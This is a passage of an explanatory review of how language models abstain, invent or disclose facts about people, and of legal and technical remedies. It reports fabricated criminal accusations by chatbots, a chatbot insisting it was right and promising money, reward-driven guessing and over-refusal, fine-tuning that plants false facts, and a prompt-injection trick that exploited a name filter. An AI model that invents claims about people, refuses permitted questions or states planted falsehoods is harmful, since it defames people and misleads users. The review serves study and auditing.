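*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods, both starting from Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. One trains the model with reinforcement learning. The other leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate component, called a selector, to decide which answers to release.

Qwen answered 2,000 trivia questions four times each, and the 8,000 answers were labelled right or wrong. The selector was trained to predict the label from the question and the answer. Its estimates were then adjusted on a further 500 questions, and an answer was released only if its estimated chance of being right was above the threshold.

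The table shows average results for thresholds of 65% and 85%. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer scores 0.15, a wrong one −0.85 and an abstention 0, so a method is useful only if its average score is positive. The last column is for NQ-Open, which was not used in training and consists of questions that people typed into Google.

| Method | Trivia questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Trivia score | NQ-Open score |
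|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 43% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning versions | 28% | 22% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Original model's own confidence, corrected | 20% | 23% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Selector | 31% | 15% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The selector answered more trivia questions than the corrected confidence filter and made fewer errors, so it improved the trade-off between answering more questions and avoiding errors. Training it three times took under two hours, while the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took nearly 24 hours.

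The four reinforcement-learning versions differed in how they grouped replies and set the penalty, but none of these changes helped consistently. Results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Terven and colleagues don't rule out teaching abstention with reinforcement learning. They trained each version on only 504 questions, and Beam's results suggest that a larger effort with carefully chosen questions can work.

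On NQ-Open, every method did worse than always abstaining. The selector was still better than the others at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but its estimates were too high for the new questions. The automatic grading was also too strict. One of the researchers reviewed a sample of 150 replies and found that 40 the program had marked wrong were right. Correcting them brought the selector's score on NQ-Open close to zero, but not above it.

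### Does reasoning make models less willing to abstain?

Developers train many current models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, by rewarding correct solutions in subjects such as maths. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that this training made models worse at abstaining. The test combines 20 sets of questions and includes over 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer outright, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out essential information.

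In one comparison, two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have than the ordinary models they were made from, even in maths and science. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave definite final answers.

Kirichenko and colleagues also traced the effect through Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Fine-tuning on example replies and training on human preferences mostly improved abstention, but the last stage, which rewards verifiably correct answers, made it worse. This fits the argument that a model learns to guess when abstaining earns no reward.

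Their models date from 2024 and early 2025, but reasoning models still have this weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every reasoning model it tested was worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones. Training the models to reason more briefly improved their abstention.

The problem is avoidable, though. Beam's results show that a small amount of abstention training can remove most of the effect of extra reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, also a reasoning model, abstained on more than half of SimpleQA questions. The deciding factor seems to be whether the reward gives any credit for abstaining.

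*AbstentionBench* is also only an indirect guide to how models handle personal facts. A model can often tell from the wording that a maths problem lacks a number, and careful reasoning should help it notice. The question "When was Orla Venderby born?" has nothing missing, but reasoning cannot reveal a date that the model never stored. Reasoning may even make a wrong answer more likely if it produces plausible grounds for a guess.

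### From trivia questions to people

Developers mostly train abstention on general questions, so it matters whether the skill carries over to questions about individuals. The evidence on transfer is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that training on several kinds of question made models better at ranking right answers above wrong ones on a set they hadn't seen, and called abstention a "meta-skill". *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found that when small models were trained on questions about facts that change over time, their ability to abstain was hard to transfer to other subjects, and that reinforcement learning made them overconfident. In *CalibraRL* (2026), success varied with which question sets the model was trained and tested on.

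Models' internal signals of familiarity carry over to new groups of people better than their abstention behaviour does. Brzezinka trained probes to separate real people from invented ones in one group, such as athletes, and tested them on another, such as writers. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.985 and 0.998, although the real people in that test were famous. This suggests that the models represent familiarity in much the same way across groups, which abstention training could use.

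*It's All Training* (2026) reports a test of Baguettotron-MoE, a model trained entirely on synthetic text written from a chosen set of sources. The model abstained on 20% of the subjects those sources covered and 67% of 600 similarly popular subjects they did not cover. About a quarter of the 600 were people. OLMoE, a model trained on text from the web, abstained on only 7% of the 600.

The difference doesn't mean that Baguettotron-MoE is more reliable. When it did write about the 600 subjects, only 62% of its checkable claims were right, compared with 81% for OLMoE, whose training data probably covered many of these subjects. The results also don't separate people from other subjects. Neither this test nor the others on transfer shows whether a model that learned to abstain on trivia will also abstain when asked for a private person's birthday.

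Trained habits can also spread further than a developer intends. When Reflection trained Beam to ask follow-up questions in tasks where it needed more information, the model began to ask unnecessary ones in ordinary conversation. Similarly, a model trained to abstain on questions about obscure people could start abstaining on questions about well-documented ones.

### Shortcuts and uneven refusal

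A model can do well in abstention training by learning which kinds of questions are usually labeled "I don't know", without using what it knows about the person. This shortcut fails on questions that break the pattern.

If most of the rare names in the training set belong to unknown people, a model may learn to refuse questions about anyone with a rare name, including a well-documented scientist. This is plausible because a name's spelling is an easy cue to learn, but nobody seems to have measured how often abstention training causes it.

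Researchers have measured refusal by type of question, though not for questions about people. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) studied models that answer questions about what a robot sees. After fine-tuning, their decisions to abstain depended heavily on words such as "who" and "design". A simple classifier given only the wording, without the images, did just as well. A model could learn a similar rule for questions about people. Since it won't know most people's birthdays, it may learn to abstain whenever a question contains the word "birthday", even when it knows the answer, as with Einstein's.

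The form of the prompt can also cause a model to abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false logic questions led models to choose it, often when they had enough evidence to decide. In 66% of these cases, the model abstained again on all three repeats, so a developer can't assume that consistent abstention reflects a lack of knowledge.

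A name alone can affect whether a model refuses to answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) put names from seven national groups into logic puzzles whose answers did not depend on the names. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 billion parameters, refused 46% of the puzzles with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names. When it did answer, its accuracy was similar for all groups. This model was an exception. For 23 of the 29 models tested, accuracy with each national group's names differed by less than 5 points from accuracy with the letters X and Y. The result does not show that models treat real people from some countries as unknown.

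Studies of invented answers are more reassuring, but they don't measure whom models decline to discuss. *NameBERT* (2026) looked at 1,041 SimpleQA questions whose answer is a person's name. GPT-4o's accuracy differed considerably between national and ethnic groups, but the mix of names among its wrong answers was close to the mix among the right ones. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked models who wrote academic papers. Chinese names made up 17.3% of the invented authors and 16.2% of the real ones, while English, Korean and Japanese names appeared about one and a half times as often as they should have.

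A model may abstain more often for one group of people simply because its training data contained less about them. If it was trained on less text about Indonesian politicians than about British ones, it should abstain on more of the Indonesians. To detect a shortcut, a researcher would have to compare people whose facts the model can recall equally well. If it can correctly give the employers of 50 politicians from each country when forced to answer, but otherwise abstains on 30 of the Indonesians and 5 of the British, it is using the name as a shortcut.

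A developer can make shortcuts less rewarding by balancing the training set. The set should contain birthdays the model knows and birthdays it doesn't, rare names of well-documented people, and both known and unknown people from every country. The model then can't use the name or the type of question alone to predict whether it should abstain.

### Training compared with repeated sampling

Instead of training a model to abstain, a developer can ask it the same question several times and give the user an answer only if the replies agree. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, uses the same kind of agreement to detect invented claims in whole passages. Checking agreement doesn't require labelled questions or access to the model's weights, and the developer doesn't have to set it up again for each new version of the model.

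Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. For the first, they fine-tuned models in the ordinary way, asked each test question ten times, and took the share of replies giving the most common answer as the confidence in that answer. For the second, they used a version of R-Tuning that measures agreement during training. They asked each training question ten times and marked the half with the least agreement as "unsure", so the trained model needed no repeated sampling in use. These are the scores on factual questions from topics outside the training set.

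| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning, ten samples per question | R-Tuning with labels from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 66 | 72 |
| LLaMA 7B | 72 | 76 |
| LLaMA 13B | 69 | 81 |

The trained models also did better in all the other comparisons, which surprised the researchers. But part of their advantage came from giving more correct answers, which also raises the score, rather than from better identifying which answers were likely to be wrong. The models are small and date from 2023.

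Sampling may work better on unfamiliar material. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied models that read text in images and found that checking whether sampled answers agree carried over to new sets of questions better than most trained methods. A trained probe did about 2% better, but only when trained on the most varied data available. A developer who can't collect realistic questions about private people may therefore do better with sampling.

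Sampling ten replies takes roughly ten times as much computing as generating one, and this applies to every question. Training takes more computing at the start but little afterwards. A selector like the one Terven and colleagues built needs just one extra step per answer.

If a model makes the same mistake every time, such as attributing a crime to the court reporter who covered it, its replies agree, and labels based on agreement would mark the question as "sure". A developer who based the labels on a comparison with a reliable record would catch the error, but only for people whose records they had checked.

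## What can be done when a model states something false or private about someone?

Training can make a model decline to answer questions about people more often, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will stop making a particular claim about a particular person. If a chatbot discloses someone's address or falsely says they committed a crime, that person can ask the developer to fix it, complain to a data protection regulator, or sue for defamation. By late 2026 the best-known complaints and lawsuits had led to one settlement, but no order to correct a model and no award of damages.

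### The right to accurate data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Its accuracy principle, Article 5(1)(d), requires companies to keep this information accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. Article 15 gives people the right to know what information a company holds about them and where it came from. Articles 16 and 17 let them demand correction and, in some circumstances, erasure.

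The Austrian privacy organization noyb has tested these rights in two complaints against OpenAI. The first, from April 2024, was about ChatGPT repeatedly giving the wrong birthday for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as noyb's founder, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way to do so. It could block replies to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but this would also block all other information about him. OpenAI also failed to tell him what data it processed about him or where the data came from. noyb objected that ChatGPT guessed instead of telling users it didn't have the date, so abstaining would have addressed much of the complaint.

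The second complaint concerned a far more damaging error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. The reply also gave his correct home town and number of sons (noyb, 2025), which tied the story to him and would have made it more believable to anyone who knew him. When he complained, OpenAI sent a template answer. noyb then asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model to give accurate results about him. It also suggested that the regulator impose a fine.

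Both cases have moved slowly, partly because regulators first had to settle which of them was responsible. Under the GDPR, a company with its main European base in one country deals mostly with that country's regulator, and OpenAI opened an office in Dublin in September 2023. noyb argued that other regulators could act on their own because the Dublin office mainly handled sales and didn't control the model, but both cases still went to the Irish regulator. *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb's log of the birthday case, shows that the Austrian regulator decided in September 2024 that it did not have sole jurisdiction, and that the Irish regulator passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's log of Holmen's complaint, whose last entry is from June 2025, shows that the Irish regulator had taken the lead on that case too.

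noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases, still showed the birthday complaint as pending about two and a half years after filing. Holmen's was still pending in about November 2026, according to noyb.

The first of three open legal questions is whether an invented statement is personal data. Meyerdierks and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), argue that it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. By that test, the GDPR would not cover a story in which Holmen slays a dragon, but would probably cover a false report of his conviction that names his home town.

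It is unclear how much a disclaimer helps. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT's output may not be accurate, which noyb treats as an admission that the system can't comply with the law. In May 2024, a task force of European regulators found such warnings useful but insufficient to meet the accuracy principle, because users are likely to take what a chatbot writes about people as fact.

Regulators have also disagreed about whether a model itself contains personal data that could be corrected. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models don't store personal data, so people's rights apply to a chatbot's output and not to the model. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, wrote that a model trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous. If Hamburg's view prevails, filtering the output may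 be enough to satisfy the law; otherwise, a person could ask for changes to the model's weights.

### Suing for defamation

In the United States, someone who sues for defamation generally must show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them, was at fault and caused harm. Public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

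Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights group as its chief financial officer. Walters had never held that post, and the suit contained no such accusation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. yam News' *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of five disputes over false AI statements, lists three of its reasons:

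- The journalist didn't believe the reply, and a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact.
- Walters could not show that OpenAI had been negligent.
- He had not shown that the reply harmed him.

The first reason may not help OpenAI in other cases. The journalist could compare the summary with the lawsuit, but a landlord who asks whether Orla Venderby has a conviction has nothing to compare the answer with and may well believe it. The ruling on negligence matters more for future plaintiffs. The court did not accept that OpenAI was negligent merely because it released a system it knew could invent claims, so a plaintiff has to identify something OpenAI should have done differently.

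Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, alleging that its models had falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. On 24 July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case. At that stage a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether he could conceivably win on them. The ruling doesn't settle whether the models' statements were false or whether Google is liable for them.

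Starbuck may struggle to prove actual malice, because a model has no knowledge or motive in the legal sense and Google's staff did not write the accusations. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls Starbuck's theory of malice "sensational" and asks what happens when a chatbot allegedly "rats out its maker". A chatbot's account of its developer's intentions would be weak evidence, since it could be made up too. A record of warnings to the company would be stronger evidence. If a model repeats an accusation months after its developer received a complaint with screenshots, the developer can't easily argue that it didn't know.

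Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over false claims that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They settled in August 2025 for an undisclosed sum, and he agreed to advise Meta on political bias and hallucination. As of 15 November 2026, yam News had found no damages awarded in any of the five disputes.

German authorities have reached different results in criminal and civil cases. In 2024 a court reporter discovered that Microsoft's Copilot described him as having committed crimes he had reported on. Prosecutors in Tübingen rejected his criminal complaint because no human being had made the accusation. But in September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok falsely claimed on X that taxpayers funded Campact, a campaigning association. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. Campact is an organization, but an individual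 could make the same argument if a model falsely stated that they had been convicted of a crime.

In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court has required proof of fault. *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (Cai, October 2026) describes the case of a student who got wrong information about a university campus from a chatbot. The chatbot insisted it was right and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court dismissed the student's claim for the money. It held that the promise didn't bind the company, that the company was not at fault because it had given warnings and taken precautions against hallucination, and that the student had suffered no actual harm. Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal would have a much stronger argument about harm, but might still lose if the company had taken reasonable precautions.

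### Asking the developer

Lawsuits are too expensive for most people. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely said he was convicted for his part in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. He dropped the plan by early 2024, mainly because of the cost. His lawyers' letter may still have had an effect, since OpenAI changed how newer versions of ChatGPT described him, and an older version returned an error message when users asked about him.

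Anyone can ask OpenAI to remove personal data from ChatGPT's replies through its privacy portal, even without an account. According to yam News, the person has to state why the information is wrong and prove their identity. OpenAI decides case by case and may refuse. An approved request affects only ChatGPT, so the person has to contact other AI companies separately, as well as any website that published the claim. Before making a request, it helps to save a screenshot, the exact question, the date, the product's name and a link to the conversation, because the same question may get a different answer the next day.

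The person should also say what the model should do instead. Holmen could ask that the model reply, "I don't have reliable information about him." A correction such as "He has never murdered anyone" would be true, but it would keep his name next to the word "murdered" and might make users wonder why.

### Blocking a name

A developer that agrees to act has four main ways to stop a model from making a claim. Suppose Hesper Quillane, the private bookkeeper from Haskmoor, finds that a model gives out her true birthdate. The table shows what a user who asks for the date would get after each fix.

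| Repair | What the developer changes | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Name block | A filter outside the model | An error message |
| Trained refusal | The model's reply to such questions | "I can't share that." |
| Unlearning | The probability of the true date | Anything from "I don't know" to a wrong date or gibberish |
| Overwriting | The date that the model links to her | A false date, stated as fact |

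A name block is the quickest remedy to set up. A program checks the text as the model writes it and stops the reply if a listed name appears. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer" and would break off with an error message however they phrased the request. They soon found other names with the same effect, including those of Hood and of Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment allegation. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed that block within days.

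Such a filter matches only the letters of a name, so it can't distinguish between people who share it. If OpenAI blocked "Orla Venderby" because ChatGPT had confused the councillor with her convicted namesake, the block would protect the councillor from the false claim, but users could no longer ask about her votes. Neither woman could get ChatGPT to draft a letter with her name in it. A teacher with a pupil called Brian Hood would have had similar trouble with a class list. OpenAI described this problem to Schrems, who wanted one date removed, not his whole public record.

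People can also exploit a block on a name. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that someone could interrupt a ChatGPT session by hiding "David Mayer" in faint type in an image. The filter was part of ChatGPT rather than the model, so developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface could still get the names. A narrower filter might stop only replies that contain both a name and a date, but it would miss a reply that refers to Quillane as "she" or spells out the date in an unusual way.

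### Training the model to refuse or forget

A developer can also fine-tune the model to refuse a question about one person's birthdate while it continues to answer other questions about her. The true date usually remains in the weights, so a cleverly worded prompt may still extract it. Unlearning is meant to remove the fact itself. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of the text the model should forget. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler variant.

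Attackers can often recover an unlearned fact by rephrasing the question or by training the model briefly on related data. The fact can also return when users round the model's weights to save memory, as many routinely do. Unlearning can damage other knowledge too, because a model uses the same weights for many facts.

Ha and colleagues compared these methods with Whiteout, their own method for overwriting a fact. The table gives their results for the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They ran each older method at a light setting that preserved most of the model's abilities and at a strong setting that stopped every disclosure. PIQA tests practical common sense with two options per question, so random guessing scores about 50%.

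| Method | Disclosures prevented, light → strong | PIQA score, light → strong |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0% | 71% |
| Trained refusal | 0% → 100% | 68% → 2% |
| Gradient ascent | 0% → 100% | 65% → 32% |
| NPO | 33% → 100% | 59% → 53% |
| Whiteout (one setting) | 100% | 71% |

The model probably scored 2% on a two-option test because it had learned to refuse almost everything. A loss of common sense alone can't explain the score, since guessing would score far higher. Ha and colleagues trained the model only on questions it should refuse, and they acknowledge that adding ordinary questions it should still answer can help. Reflection, by contrast, included correct answers when it taught Beam to abstain. The comparison shows that careless refusal training is very harmful, but a developer who mixed in ordinary questions could expect a better result.

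None of these methods suits Holmen's case particularly well. Unlearning and overwriting assume that the model has stored a fact, but the murder story probably had no source in the training text. If a developer suppressed that one story, the model would still know almost nothing about Holmen and might invent a different crime. It needs to either look him up or decline to answer questions about him. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that ChatGPT no longer repeated the story in March 2025, a change noyb attributed to ChatGPT's new web search. The model may still make false claims about him when it answers without search.

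### How much do models disclose?

Whiteout addresses the opposite problem, when a model has learned a true fact that someone wants to keep private. To find out how common this is, Ha and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 on 28 public figures, including technology executives, athletes and federal judges. They used ten differently worded prompts for each type of fact, including email addresses.

| Type of fact | What they counted | Rate |
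|---|---|---|
| Birthday | A precise date | 100% |
| Email address | A consistent answer | 58% |
| Home address | A consistent answer | 54% |

They treat these figures as rates of leakage, but a precise or consistent answer isn't necessarily true. They don't report checking the email and home addresses against real ones. The prompts also included "Give detailed answers", which would encourage a model to produce a full date whether or not it had one. DeepSeek-V3 gave precise dates for Kalai's birthday too, all of them wrong.

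The birthdays of such famous people were probably mostly right. For the later experiments, Ha and colleagues checked each birthday on Wikipedia and kept those that six models all gave at least 80% of the time. The addresses are more doubtful. When a model gave nonsense or several versions of an email or home address, the researchers trained the model on made-up values so that they would have something to protect. The 54% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often this small model disclosed a real home address.

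### How Whiteout works

Ha and colleagues start from the idea that a private fact is a link between a person and a value. A model can keep both "Hesper Quillane" and "9 May" as long as it no longer connects them. Whiteout replaces the link in three steps:

1. A program picks a false value. For a birthday, it chooses a random date. For a home address, it combines a common street name and house number with a real city, then uses a postal database to confirm that the address doesn't exist. For an email, it uses an invalid domain.
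2. The model itself writes about ten varied sentences that state the false value, such as "Hesper Quillane was born on 3 June 1974." Models that reason before answering also need examples of reasoning that lead to the false date.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on these sentences in the ordinary way.

Whiteout never trains directly against the true date. It doesn't need to, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. If q is the probability of the false date and p that of the true one, then

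p ≤ 1 − q

Training that raises the probability q of another answer to 99% leaves at most 1% for p, the probability of the true date. The training penalty, −log q, reaches its minimum of zero when q is 1, so training has a natural place to stop. Gradient ascent instead rewards the model for lowering log p, which has no minimum. Cutting p from 1% to 0.01% gives the same reward as cutting it from 0.01% to 0.0001%, and so on forever. This helps explain why unlearning can go on changing the weights until the model produces gibberish. Ha and colleagues proved the result for one-token answers and measured what happens to longer ones.

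In one example, Llama 3.2 gave the correct birth month a probability of 99% before Whiteout and 0.14% afterwards. Even when the researchers supplied the correct month, the model continued with the false day.

### What the tests found

Ha and colleagues tested Whiteout on six open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, using facts about 21 real public figures and 29 invented people. They asked for each fact 100 times. Before the repair, the models disclosed the protected value in about 88% to almost 100% of answers. Afterwards they never disclosed it, even when the question described the person without a name or asked for a birthday indirectly.

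Ten sentences were enough to overwrite a fact that the model had learned from up to 1,000 examples, but a fact learned from 10,000 examples took 100 sentences. The researchers also protected up to 500 birthdays at once in three of the models, and scores on tests of reasoning and safety changed by only a few percentage points. In a small check on five famous people, the models still answered questions about their education, profession and works correctly.

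The researchers tried several attacks that defeat other methods, and none recovered a protected value. They told models not to refuse, demanded up to ten alternative answers, supplied the birth year and asked for the rest, rounded the models' weights, and retrained models on four of five protected facts to see whether the fifth would return. Prompts that break refusals don't work here because the model isn't refusing.

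Whiteout also worked on GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for about $0.14 per fact. That test covered only four famous people's birthdays and the addresses of two public buildings, because the model already declined to give home addresses.

These are strong results for facts that a model has memorized, but they don't cover an important side effect. Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can make a model hallucinate more about other subjects, and every Whiteout sentence is an unfamiliar "fact". The reasoning tests would not detect this. Ha and colleagues didn't measure whether the repaired models still gave the right birthdays for people who had made no request, or whether they invented more birthdays for strangers.

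Whiteout also assumes that the fact is no longer online, since a model with search could otherwise still find it. Quillane would have to give her true details to whoever verifies her request, and then rely on every developer to repeat the repair for each new model. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that users have already downloaded.

### Protecting someone with a falsehood

After Whiteout, a model asked for Quillane's birthday would state a date its developer knows is false. noyb's first complaint was about the same behaviour, a chatbot that gave a wrong birthday when it should have admitted that it didn't know the date. Unlike Schrems, who objected to the false date, Quillane would have asked for one.

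Her request makes the falsehood easier to defend, because a stranger has no right to know her birthday. A false date also reveals less than a refusal, which may show that information is being withheld. But her agreement probably isn't enough under the GDPR. According to the European Data Protection Board's guidance on consent, a person's consent doesn't release a company from the basic principles of Article 5, which include accuracy. The developer could reply that an invented date isn't personal data. That argument looks weak under Meyerdierks and Jansen's test, because Whiteout is designed to make the date appear factual.

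Overwriting a true date with a false one also deceives users, including those with legitimate reasons to ask. A relative might put the false date on a family tree, or a clinic's receptionist might use it to search for the person's file. Such errors are hard to catch because overwriting removes the usual signs of a guess. More than 80% of the repaired models' answers matched the planted value exactly, so the false date will usually pass if someone samples the model twice and checks whether the answers agree, as in Kalai and colleagues' method. Ha and colleagues used a statistical test for training data to confirm that the true dates no longer stood out, but the same test identified the false dates as something the models had learned.

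Wider use would also make it harder to trust a model about anyone. If users know that developers plant false birthdays on request, they have to doubt the true ones too. People with worse motives can use the method just as effectively. With five sentences per fact, the researchers made two models state that the White House is in Salt Lake City and that the First World War started in 1873. OpenAI's service rejected some of their attempts to change well-known facts, including Hillary Clinton's birthday, but accepted false birthdays for Abraham Lincoln and three living people. Ha and colleagues want developers to verify who is asking before they change a fact about a person, but leave the design of such checks to future work.

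A developer could avoid most of the dishonesty by training the model to answer, "I don't give out private birthdates," and overwriting the date with a false one only as a backup. Ordinary users would then get a true statement, and only someone who got past the refusal would see the false date. Ha and colleagues didn't test this combination, and the model would still contain a planted falsehood about Quillane, but far fewer people would read it.

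## How can one check that false claims about people have stopped?

A single answer that omits a false claim is weak evidence that the developer has fixed it, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A useful test covers several kinds of people, measures abstentions as well as errors, and includes enough answers to catch a claim that appears only occasionally. Anyone with access to a chatbot and some volunteers can run such a test.

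### Whom to ask about

The test needs four groups of names, because each group exposes a different fault.

| Group | Good response | Fault it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Private people who consent and check the answers themselves | A true statement or an abstention | False claims about people with little public record |
| Well-known people | The fact | Over-abstention, and damage to other knowledge |
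| Invented names | An abstention | Guessing from the name alone |
| Names close to a famous person's | An abstention, or a question about who is meant | Giving one person's facts to another |

Private people matter most in this check, and tests such as PersonQA can't replace them because those tests use only publicly available facts. Hesper Quillane, a bookkeeper, can establish that she has no convictions, which a web search can't do.

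The tester should ask about the same facts for every volunteer. The 155 people Staufer and colleagues surveyed worried most about models producing their phone numbers, medical conditions and places of residence. But in the later studies, participants chose which facts to test, and fewer than 3% chose phone numbers or medical conditions. Volunteers may be more willing to test sensitive facts if they can mark the answers on their own computers, without anyone else learning the true values. The developer still receives the volunteers' names, and volunteers should know this before they agree.

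The test includes well-known people because a model that refuses to discuss anybody would pass on the other three groups. For invented names, every specific claim is false, so a program can do most of the scoring. The tester should first check that no real person has the name. Şenol and colleagues kept a record of these checks for the people they invented.

For the last group, the tester can change a letter in a celebrity's name and add a town and a job that don't fit the celebrity. If the celebrity is a footballer, a good reply would be "Did you mean the footballer?" The worst reply combines the celebrity's history with the added town, because the result looks like a record of a real private person.

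The Swiss team behind Apertus, a family of open models, ran a small check of this kind by hand on its two chat models before release. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that a user asks about a private person, gets a false answer, assumes that the model has inside information and acts on the answer. One test prompt asked what the model knew about a named person. Another stated that the person held a prominent post at a known institution and asked which lawsuits they were facing, which assumes that there are some.

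The models consistently refused to provide information about private people in all the languages tested, but they did less well on names similar to those of notable public figures. The team judged the risk sufficiently mitigated because it believed no confusion with a real person was possible in these cases. That may be true of the names it tried, but a private person can easily have a name one letter away from a celebrity's. The team also doesn't report how many names it tried or how often the models failed, so readers can't tell whether the failure rate was closer to one in a hundred or one in two.

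### What to vary

The test should include an open question ("Who is Orla Venderby?"), a direct one ("Has Orla Venderby ever been convicted of a crime?") and one that assumes the claim is true ("What year was Orla Venderby convicted?"), because a model may leave the accusation out of its answer to the first and still repeat it in answer to the third. The test should also include a question that describes her without naming her, since a filter that looks for her name would miss it.

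**Language.** The Apertus models resisted confirming false medical claims, but less so in languages with less training text. The same could happen with claims about people. Staufer and colleagues used only English prompts and warn that results may differ in other languages and scripts.

A model may also abstain at first and then guess when the user asks it to. The HalluHard test therefore includes **follow-up questions**. A separate model writes two for each of the test's 950 opening questions, which cover law, research, medicine and programming. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it.

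HalluHard doesn't cover questions about people, but the size of that gap is a good reason to run every question with and without search and report the results separately. With search on, the answers also depend on which pages the search finds that day, and search may only be hiding a false claim, as it may have done in Holmen's case.

Three wordings in two languages, with and without search, make 12 versions of a question. Asking each version five times gives 60 answers about one fact for one person. Each repeat should start in a new conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. Staufer and colleagues recommend that audit tools record the prompts, the model and its version, the time and the number of calls. Without that record, a developer who gets a different answer can't tell whether the model or the question has changed.

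### Four figures to report together

Suppose a model gets R questions right and W wrong, out of N in total, and abstains on the rest. The tester should report four figures:

- **Coverage**, the share of questions answered: (R + W) / N
- **Error rate among answers**: W / (R + W)
- **Wrong answers over all questions**: W / N
- **Over-abstention**: of the questions the model could have answered correctly and properly, the share it declined.

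The share of answers that are wrong shows how far a user can trust a reply. The share of all questions, including declined ones, that get a wrong answer is a better measure of harm to the people described. To estimate how often the model declines unnecessarily, the tester can repeat the declined questions with an instruction to always answer. If the model then answers a question correctly in most attempts, it didn't need to decline. The tester should exclude from these figures any questions that the model should refuse whatever it knows, such as requests for a home address, and count disclosures of such facts separately.

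A model can improve on one of these figures by getting worse on another. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with five published methods for making models more factual, then gave each version the same 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The table shows the original model and three of the trained versions, with the error columns calculated from the published shares.

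| Version | Coverage | Wrong among answers | Wrong over all questions | Right over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 82% | 15% | 3.4% |
| FLAME | 15% | 79% | 12% | 3.2% |
| FactGRPO | 59% | 91% | 53% | 5.2% |
| FAITH | 100% | 95% | 95% | 4.9% |

FactGRPO did best on right answers, raising their number from 34 to 52, but it also raised the number of wrong answers from 154 to 534. FLAME gave 37 fewer wrong answers than the original model and only two fewer right ones, which would be a good trade if further training runs gave similar results.

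Both error figures can also improve while a model becomes almost useless. Amatya and colleagues tested the published version of a model trained with another method, KnowRL, on 500 SimpleQA questions. The share of its answers that were right rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, roughly the gain its developers had reported. But the model declined 93% of the questions, up from 10% before training. Its right answers fell from nine to two, and its wrong answers fell from about 440 to 33. KnowRL's reward helps explain the refusals, because it gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Declining therefore has a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below two-thirds.

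### Checking a biography claim by claim

A biography can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so it can't simply be marked right or wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that many later tests build on. The researchers asked three early systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages and scored the results as follows.

1. They set aside the replies in which the system declined to answer.
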